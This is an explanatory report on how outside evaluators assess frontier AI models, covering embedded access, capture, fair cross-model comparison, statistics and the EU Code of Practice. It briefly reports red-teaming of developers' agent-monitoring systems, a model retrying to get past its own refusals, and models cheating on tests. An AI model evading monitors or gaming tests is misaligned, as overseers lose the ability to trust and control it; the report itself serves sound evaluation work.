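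In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluation in September 2026 and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started to receive such access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise, own no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it.

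Embedded evaluators can examine things that tests of a finished model can't cover. METR's *Updates* lists two examples from 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A developer that relies on monitoring to control its agents needs to know about such vulnerabilities, even if the agents score well on a benchmark.

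Several groups want common terms for embedding outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for doing so. Its earlier standard for external evaluations, AEF-1, calls for enough technical access to assess the features under test. Charnock and colleagues describe this as including system prompts, information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. Apollo Research, which argued after the Hugging Face attack that evaluators need the same access as employees, has written *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*. The research organisation GovAI has published a white paper on the subject.

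In its *Call for participants* for an online workshop in January 2027, the European Commission's AI Office seeks proposals on who should qualify as an embedded evaluator, what they should see and for how long, and who should settle disputes when they want to widen an investigation. It suggests that access might include models used only inside the company, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. METR's access for its November assessment would have fallen short of that list, because it did not include the unreleased models themselves.

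The Office also asks when a company should be able to redact or delay a report, and for how long. METR's terms partly address this, because readers at least know where redactions affected the conclusions. An expiry date for redactions would improve these terms. A training method that gives a company an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and the evaluator could then publish the evidence behind its conclusions.

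### Closer access and capture

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its outlook or fear losing their place there. This is called capture, and it can happen without anyone acting dishonestly. An evaluator might give the company's explanations the benefit of the doubt more often than an outsider would.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough of AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff. He also argues that METR is too small for the job and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. He rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because a bank can't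 dismiss its supervisor.

Gyges is right about authority, and Anthropic's promise of access doesn't change that. The case that METR is already captured is weaker. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it criticised the public wording of the August report. METR also has other sources of money, and in August it listed about $71 million in new funding commitments. The finding that Anthropic had sped up is weaker evidence of independence, because Amodei had already been warning about the same trend.

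Closer access can be worth some risk of capture. Suppose outside evaluators miss 30% of a model's serious dangers, while embedded evaluators miss only 10% but sometimes keep quiet about what they find. The embedded evaluators would still report more dangers unless they withheld more than about 22% of their findings. But real evaluators probably wouldn't withhold findings at random. They would face the most pressure to stay silent when a finding threatened a major release, which is also when the public most needs to hear about it.

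In its call, the AI Office mentions two possible safeguards: rotating individual evaluators and requiring a waiting period before they move between evaluating a company and working for it. A drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator needs weeks to learn how the company works. Neither safeguard limits the company's power to choose its evaluators and end their access. A regulator could reduce that power by approving the evaluators in advance, requiring the company to explain any refusal or early termination, and giving evaluators a protected way to send it findings that the company wants to redact.

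## Comparing different models on the same test

An independent evaluator with good access to two companies' models can still compare them badly. Two scores are comparable when the difference between them comes from the models and not from how the evaluator ran or graded the test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science divides comparability into two parts. The first is how evaluators score outputs, including the marking guide and the graders. This should always be the same for every model. The second is how the models generate those outputs, including the prompts and inference settings. Whether these should also be the same depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

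### Scoring every model alike

Suppose one model completes 60 of 100 tasks and refuses 10, while another completes 65 and refuses none. The first model scores higher, 70% to 65%, if refusals count as successes, as they did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, but lower, 60% to 65%, if they count as failures. When a regulator takes each score from a different developer's report, the gap may reflect different scoring rules as much as differences between the models.

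The same grading model can accept wrong answers more often from one tested model than from another. For example, two models might each answer 40% of questions correctly, and the grader might accept all the right answers. If it also accepts 10% of the first model's wrong answers and 25% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more confidently, the scores will be 46% and 55%. The evaluator should therefore check the automatic grades against human ones separately for each model.

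The rule for combining repeated attempts can also change which model scores higher. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. It warns that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. Suppose one model always solves the same six tasks out of ten and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. With a single attempt per task, the first scores 60% and the second averages 50%. If any success in five attempts counts, the first still scores 60%, but the second averages about 97%.

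### Identical settings or best effort for each model

Evaluators disagree about whether to run every model under identical conditions. The main argument for doing so is that any difference in results must then come from the model. Identical settings are also cheap, easy for another team to repeat, and hard for an evaluator to adjust in favour of one company. They show which model does better under those conditions.

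The argument against identical conditions is that they can still favor some models over others. An evaluator who wrote a prompt while working with one company's models has already tuned it to them. The International Network notes that a model's poor performance with one prompt gives little indication of what it could do with a better one. A capable attacker would look for a better prompt. Evaluators can instead give each model the best prompts, tools and settings they can find, to test what a skilled person could get out of it.

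The weakness of best effort is that the effort may be unequal. An evaluator who has worked with one company's models for years and first saw another's last week will probably get more out of the first. A partial remedy is to standardise the elicitation work instead of the settings, for instance by giving each model the same number of staff hours and the same tuning tasks. The evaluator can then report both results, as in this invented example:

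| | Same settings for both | After 40 hours of tuning for each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model A | 40% | 45% |
| Model B | 25% | 44% |

A novice who downloads a standard scaffold would get much more help from model A, but a skilled criminal group could do about equally well with either. A regulator deciding whether model B has crossed a capability threshold should use the 44% figure.

If running both versions in full is too expensive, the evaluator can at least check whether the ranking changes under a second set of conditions. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, performed about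 as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI then used its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed one.

### Differences that disturb a comparison

Most models let the user choose how much reasoning they do, but the settings have no common unit. The comparison table in *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's documentation for the model of that name, lists most models at "max" effort, GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", and Claude Fable 5 at "max, w/ fallback", which probably means that another model handled some requests. Two companies' "max" settings may involve very different amounts of computation. An evaluator who wants to know the most each model can do should run it at its highest setting and report the tokens used and the cost.

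Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once (about a million tokens for Kimi K3). If the scaffold summarises every model's earlier work after 200,000 tokens, a model with a long context loses an advantage it would have in real use. If the scaffold summarises only at each model's own limit, the models work with different amounts of memory. Either rule can be reasonable, but the evaluator should report which one was used and how often each model's work was summarised.

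Models also learn particular formats for using tools. One may edit a file by listing the changed lines and another by rewriting the whole file. A scaffold that accepts only the first format will make the second model's formatting errors look like weaker hacking ability. The evaluator should give every model tools with the same functions, let each model use its usual format, and report the share of commands that failed because of formatting.

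Developers often build scaffolds around their own models, which can skew a comparison. Running both models on both companies' scaffolds helps separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. If model A scores higher on both, the scaffold probably doesn't explain its lead. If each model scores higher only on its own company's scaffold, the evaluator should report the result as a comparison of two products, each a model combined with its scaffold.

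A team of agents is harder to compare with a single agent. Ten agents with 10 million tokens each have the same total budget as one agent with 100 million, but they can try ten approaches at once and may finish much sooner. The evaluator should count the whole team's tokens and cost, report the elapsed time, and test the other model as a team too if an attacker could run it that way.

Evaluators should handle refusals the same way for every model. To compare ability, they should turn off as many safeguards as possible and report how many refusals remain. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and got past the refusals by retrying. Cheating rates also differ between models, so reviewers have to check every model's logs with equal care.

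Results for an open-weight model can also depend on the host, the company or laboratory whose computers run it. Hosts may offer different context lengths. They may also use quantisation, which saves memory by storing the model's weights with less numerical precision and can make the model worse. The International Network warns that software bugs and badly configured chat templates (the formatting that marks who is speaking) can also degrade a model without obviously changing its average score. It recommends a small trial to check that results roughly match published ones. This should catch a badly broken setup but would easily miss a loss of a few points.

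Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to run with weights of about four bits each, so that level of quantisation is part of the design. Even at that precision, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, which is more than many evaluators' hardware can handle. Those evaluators have to use an outside host and should record which one, along with the precision and context length at which it ran the model.

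Readers rarely get this much detail. Ghosh and colleagues checked published results for agent tasks and found that none included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

### Plotting scores against cost

Models given equal token budgets can differ greatly in cost. UK AISI estimated costs from the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open models on other hosts, where the actual cost may have been different.

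| Models compared | One 100-million-token run on a cyber range | Average per task, on tasks both always solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

An attacker with $85 could make one full-length attempt with Opus 4.5 or about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success with Opus and a 2% chance with DeepSeek (invented figures), the attacker would do better with DeepSeek, the weaker model, because 71 independent attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success. This assumes that DeepSeek can complete every step and that failures don't alert the defenders.

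A curve of score against tokens or money shows differences between models better than a single score. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Someone who saw only the final scores might have concluded that GLM-5.2 was slower throughout. AISI adds that the curve can't show why a model stalled, which could be because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

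### Pairing the results

Even a perfectly fair comparison is subject to chance. Suppose model A answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 87 of the same questions correctly. If an analyst treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.050

or 5.0 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 4-point difference, from about −6 to 14.

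This ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Suppose both were right on 80 and both wrong on 10. Of the other 10, A alone was right on three and B alone on seven. Only these 10 questions distinguish the models. A paired analysis uses them directly. With *b* questions that only A got right, *c* that only B got right and *n* questions in total, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(10 − 0.16) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.031

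The interval narrows to about −2 to 10. It still includes zero, so B may be no better than A. If the same pattern held on a longer test, the paired interval would exclude zero after about 240 questions, and the unpaired one after about 610.

Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If A's successes were unrelated to B's, the models would disagree on about 26 questions instead of 10, and pairing would not narrow the interval. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on individual questions. For two models of similar accuracy, correlations in that range would make the interval 16% to 45% narrower without extra testing. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which used the formula above to compare models before and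 after further training, reports paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

The formula is unreliable when the models disagree on only a few questions. Two equally good models that disagree on four questions would split them 4–0 one way or the other an eighth of the time. Yet if B alone were right on all four, the formula would give an interval from 0.2 to 7.8, which would seem to establish that B was better. An exact test avoids this mistake, and the *evalci* software in Chandrahas (2026) switches to one when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

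Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how far apart two models' scores must be for the difference to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If both models score around 50%, the gap must be about 12 points without pairing, about 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over many answers to each question. Repeating short questions is affordable, but repeating an attack that costs hundreds of dollars per run is much less so.

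Pairing requires the result for every question, and developers often publish only averages. Chandrahas therefore used the weaker unpaired method on a public table of nine older models' scores on a 14,042-question test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Without a correction, 36 comparisons of equally good models would produce about two false differences on average. A regulator can use the stronger paired method by asking developers for results on each task.

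How certain a ranking looks also depends on the range of questions it is meant to cover. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. The ranking was clear for those exact questions. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger range, several models' possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. On the virology questions alone, nearly all the models were indistinguishable. A model's overall rank can therefore be a poor guide to its rank in the subject that matters to a biosecurity official.

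They also suggest setting a margin below which a difference has no practical importance. If a regulator sets that margin at five points, the paired interval of −2 to 10 means that the models may be equal for practical purposes, or B may be better by an amount that matters. A non-significant difference does not prove that two models are equally dangerous. To support that claim, the whole interval would have to lie between −5 and 5.

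### NIST's mixed models

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), treats the same problem more formally by distinguishing two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all possible questions of that kind. Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions the test included.

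To estimate generalized accuracy, they use generalized linear mixed models. These are statistical models, unrelated to the AI models under test. In a simple version, the probability *p* that an AI model answers a question correctly follows from

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The software estimates a separate ability for each AI model and treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, so every model's answers help establish how hard each question is.

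Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on three general benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the method's accuracy estimates were close to the ordinary averages but often had narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, an evaluator could say which model did better on the test without being able to say which was better at that kind of question.

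The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry was especially hard for the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and that the question writers' own difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the models found the questions. The models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their results varied less between attempts at the same question but more between different questions. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more on the table task, while repeating questions would improve it more on the logical fallacies task.

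The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions that analysts can only partly check, such as that the questions resemble a random sample from a larger population. That is plausible for science questions but harder to defend for dangerous-capability tasks that experts chose because each represents a particular step in an attack. If the test is a single cyber range, there is no variation between tasks to base an estimate on.

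### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 23 July, the British institute UK AISI and the American institute CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. They used ExploitBench, with 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and The Last Ones, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The overall scores in the first row come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

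| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into full control of what the target runs | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the US models and above GLM-5.2.

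The institutes turned off the US models' safeguards for the tests. Kimi K3 had its own safeguards, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals did not obviously disadvantage either side. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, so its overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider interval than the other models' ratings, which cover more kinds of task. The institutes did not name the US models, so outsiders can't check how much more practice the evaluators had with them.

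Chance can't explain the gap with the US models. A model that fails on all 41 flaws has a success rate below about 7%, with 95% confidence, while the US average was 49%. The count of complete attacks is weaker evidence, because two equally good models would about 6% of the time produce a split at least as uneven as one success against six.

Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain on ExploitBench alone. The difference is 8 points, with an interval of about −11 to 27 points if the scores are treated as independent and each flaw as either solved or unsolved. Both simplifications probably make the interval too wide, and the institutes could narrow it by comparing the two models' results on each flaw. The Last Ones also supports Kimi K3's lead, as do tests by the security firm Irregular, which ran Kimi K3 on its own computers with different tasks.

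Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of them. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Kimi K3 solved no challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved about one in seven of those below the top level. Kimi K3 therefore ranked between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models in an evaluation with a different evaluator, host and set of tasks.

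Different settings could change the size of the gap. The 100-million-token limit may have cut off Kimi K3 while it was making progress, and the institutes published its average at the limit without a curve of steps against tokens. In its separate study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI said that its setup probably underestimated open models slightly because it had not tuned anything for them. The same may be true of Kimi K3. But better elicitation would have to more than double Kimi K3's ExploitBench score to close the gap, and the US models might also improve with extra work. Kimi K3 would probably still rank below the US models as of July 2026, but the months-long lead that such a ranking implies is much less certain.

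The order could be different for an official who wants to know which model helps an anonymous attacker most. The public versions of the US models have their safeguards on, and their developers can ban users. Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 privately, and the institutes found that it would attempt attacks as released. To test this, evaluators would have to compare Kimi K3 with the public US versions and limit testers to the jailbreaks and computing power that such an attacker could obtain.

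## Comparing results from one release to the next

A regulator also needs to compare a developer's new model with its previous one. The two are usually tested in different months, and the evaluator may have changed the tasks, the scaffold or the grader in between. Any difference in scores may then be due more to changes in the test than to differences between the models.

### Why a series breaks

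Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Dangerous-capability tests can saturate faster. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so later models cannot score higher. The Astra models also beat Zero Energy in the first results AISI published from it. Leaked answers are harder to notice than saturation because they raise scores just as real improvement would.

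A new scaffold can also raise scores. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, so the 13.3-point rise combines the effects of model and scaffold. If the older model scored 6% in the new scaffold (an invented figure), the scaffold would account for 3.5 points and the newer model for 9.8.

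A stricter grader can lower a model's score even if its answers stay the same, and so can removing solved tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from a set of tests based on its own work once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but the average score is no longer comparable with earlier ones. A model that scores 100% on one task and 60% on nine others averages 64%, and falls to 60% when the evaluator removes the first task.

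A developer may update a model without changing its name. Epoch therefore includes the version date and reasoning setting in its data labels, such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07_medium".

### What records and reruns can repair

A version record shows which scores belong to the same series. To join two series, the evaluator usually has to recalculate or rerun something.

| What changed | Repair | Limit |
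|---|---|---|
| Grader | Grade the old answers again | The evaluator must have kept them |
| Task set | Recalculate both scores on the tasks that the two versions share | The shared tasks may be the easy ones |
| Scaffold or token budget | Run the older model in the new setup | The developer may have withdrawn the model |
| Leaked answers | Run both models on new tasks | The old scores stay unreliable |
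| Saturation | Run both models on harder tasks | The older model may score close to zero |
| Model updated under the same name | Get the exact version from the developer, and rerun a small fixed set of tasks regularly | A small set can't reveal small changes |

METR corrected its series of time horizons in March 2026, after it found a mistake in the statistics behind them. The correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20% and earlier models' results by less, according to 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The mistake had therefore made progress look faster than it was. METR could correct it without testing the models again because it still had the results of every run.

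The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but not to keep the model available for reruns. A regulator could ask a developer to give evaluators access to each withdrawn model until the evaluators have run it alongside its successor.

### Linking one test to another

If an old test has saturated, the evaluator needs a way to put scores from a harder test on the same scale. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this by separating a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The chance of a correct answer is

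*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the question's difficulty and *a* is the slope, which determines how quickly success rises with ability. With a slope of 1, this is the formula that NIST used to compare models on the same test.

The formula shows that saturation makes two models harder to tell apart. On questions with difficulty 0 and slope 1, models with abilities of 4 and 5 score 98.2% and 99.3%. On questions of difficulty 4, they score 50% and 73%. If the two models' results are independent, it takes about 730 of the easy questions for the gap to exceed its 95% margin of error, but only about 32 of the hard ones.

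An evaluator can link two tests through shared questions or shared models. If the evaluator replaces half the questions, the other half can link the tests. If a model does as well as before on the shared questions but worse on the new ones, the new questions are probably harder. With no shared questions, the evaluator can run one model on both tests. Suppose model A scores 73% on an old test of difficulty 0 and 27% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. Model A's ability is 1, so the new test has a difficulty of 2. Model B takes only the new test and scores 50%. Its ability is therefore 2, and it would probably have scored 88% on the old test.

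A comparison that relies on a single shared model is easily distorted by an error in that model's score. If a broken tool reduced model A's score on the new test from 38% to 27%, the evaluator would overestimate the test's difficulty by half a point, and model B's ability by the same amount. Using several shared models makes such errors easier to find and lets the evaluator estimate the slope.

All this assumes that one scale fits every model, so that questions hard for one model are also hard for the others. The assumption fails if one model is better at mathematics and another at software. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. With four scales, an evaluator can better describe models with uneven abilities, but needs more results for each model and no longer gets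 a single ranking.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch uses published scores and its own tests to estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that this allows comparisons between models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

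Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates every other model's score relative to those two, with a 90% interval. The scores have no meaning on their own, but when the index began, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a two-point lead would mean a time horizon about a third longer.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. By 23 October 2026, Fable 5.1's score was 166, tied with Gemini 4 Argon, and Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Anyone comparing two releases should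 therefore take both scores from the same edition of the index.

The index is also less able to distinguish between strong models when its benchmarks are too easy. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. By Epoch's formula, models with index scores of 164 and 166 should score about 82% and 84% on WeirdML, and 98.0% and 98.7% on ARC-AGI, so neither benchmark separates them well. Epoch lists a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, and stronger models will have fewer such scores unless Epoch keeps adding harder tests.

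A bigger limitation for a regulator is the index's sparse coverage of cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability.

The general index can also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Epoch gave models tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors. The two roughly tied on the index, but on the job tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Neither model met Epoch's standard for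 employees.

The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so a few tasks could explain much of the gap. The gap is still a reason not to treat a tie on the index as evidence that two models are equally capable at a particular job. It may also show how much a minor release can change. If Epoch kept the same tasks and grading in both rounds, Fable gained 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while Astra gained none between 6 and 6.2.

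### METR's time horizon

METR's scale uses human working time as the measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
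3. METR fits a logistic curve, the same shape as in item response theory, to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest, so it doesn't have an even chance on every task of about that length. The horizon also isn't the length of time the model works.

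Because human times set the difficulty, one model's results don't change another's score as they can on Epoch's index. But the scale depends heavily on the choice of tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that this choice often makes horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Horizons also depend on the shape of the curve. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, reasonable alternative methods reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours might therefore have horizons of 6.5 and 4 hours under another method.

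The tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. Understanding AI reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, so a successor with twice the horizon could easily fall inside it. A paired comparison on the same tasks would be more precise, unless both models solve nearly all of them.

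METR has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, so those tasks add almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR enlarged the set in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new version nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

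Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of human work. If three people each attempted 50 new tasks of 40 hours, they would need 6,000 hours in total, or more than three working years. An evaluator could save time by using expert estimates of task length, but the resulting scale would be less certain.

### When an old evaluation can cover a new model

The Code of Practice lets a signatory do less evaluation of a new model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The signatory decides this separately for each risk, so a model might qualify as similarly safe on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

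The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model that was already on the market when the Code was published can also serve as the reference, even though it was never assessed under the Code. In both cases, the company must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

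According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the new model must then meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company may ignore minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
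- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

A model that qualifies for a risk doesn't need external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months.

The condition on scores is weak if the benchmark has saturated. The models with abilities of 4 and 5 would differ by only 1.1 points on the easy questions, and a company might call that negligible. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, but a regulator could adopt a more specific rule, like Epoch's, and disregard any benchmark on which the reference model scores above 90%.

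A small test is also inadequate because it can easily miss an improvement. If both models score 50% and their results are independent, the company needs about 1,500 questions to rule out, with 95% confidence, an improvement of more than three percentage points. Pairing the results by question reduces that number. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error, so uncertainty should count against the exemption.

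Small increases could also add up over several releases. Suppose a company treats two points as negligible and its reference model scores 40%. If it compares each release with the one before, the fifth could score 50% and still qualify. If it compares every release with the original reference, none can score above 42% and still qualify. The Code seems to require the second method, since a company that skipped parts of the full assessment for a model can't easily claim to have completed it. The AI Office could confirm this.

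If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the missing assessments for the newer model. A company that releases models every few months might have replaced the newer model by then.

### Updates and triggers for retesting

A signatory must update its Model Report when something materially undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, a larger inference budget, a serious incident, or better evaluation methods. A better scaffold can therefore require an updated report on an existing model. If the signatory makes the change deliberately and plans to release it, it must complete the full assessment and update the report before the release.

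For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, inference computation or the tools available to the model. The companies' policies also name a level of cyber ability at which a model may need further assessment, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

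These triggers can give very different results for a minor update that greatly improves one ability. In an invented example, a company updates a model after three months with 3% more training computation, mostly to train it to debug software. The model's general index score rises by one point, and its score on a quiz about hacking stays at 80%, but its success rate at turning known flaws into working attacks rises from 15% to 45%.

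| Trigger for a full retest | Would this update set it off? |
|---|---|
| Training computation doubles | No, it rose by 3% |
| Six months have passed | No, not for another three months |
| The general index rises by five points | No, it rose by one |
| The hacking quiz score rises by five points | No, it stayed the same |
| The score on building attacks rises by five points | Yes |
| The company trains the model on a skill used in the threat model | Yes, if the company recognises that debugging helps with hacking |

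Under the Code, this model should lose the exemption for cyberattacks but might keep it for biological weapons. If the company had run only the quiz, it could claim to meet the condition on scores. An official could still object under the condition on known differences, because the company knew what it had trained the model to do. The official could check the Model Report, which has to describe how the model's development differs from that of the company's other models.

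Large jumps in one ability do happen, though the clearest public example came from a major new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build attacks. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, according to the summary by jc-aiwiki. Epoch could measure this because it had a scale for cyber ability. Its domain scales suit one-off jumps, but Epoch adjusts them all to rise at the same pace as the general index, so they can't show which domain is improving fastest over the years.

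### Quick screening or full testing

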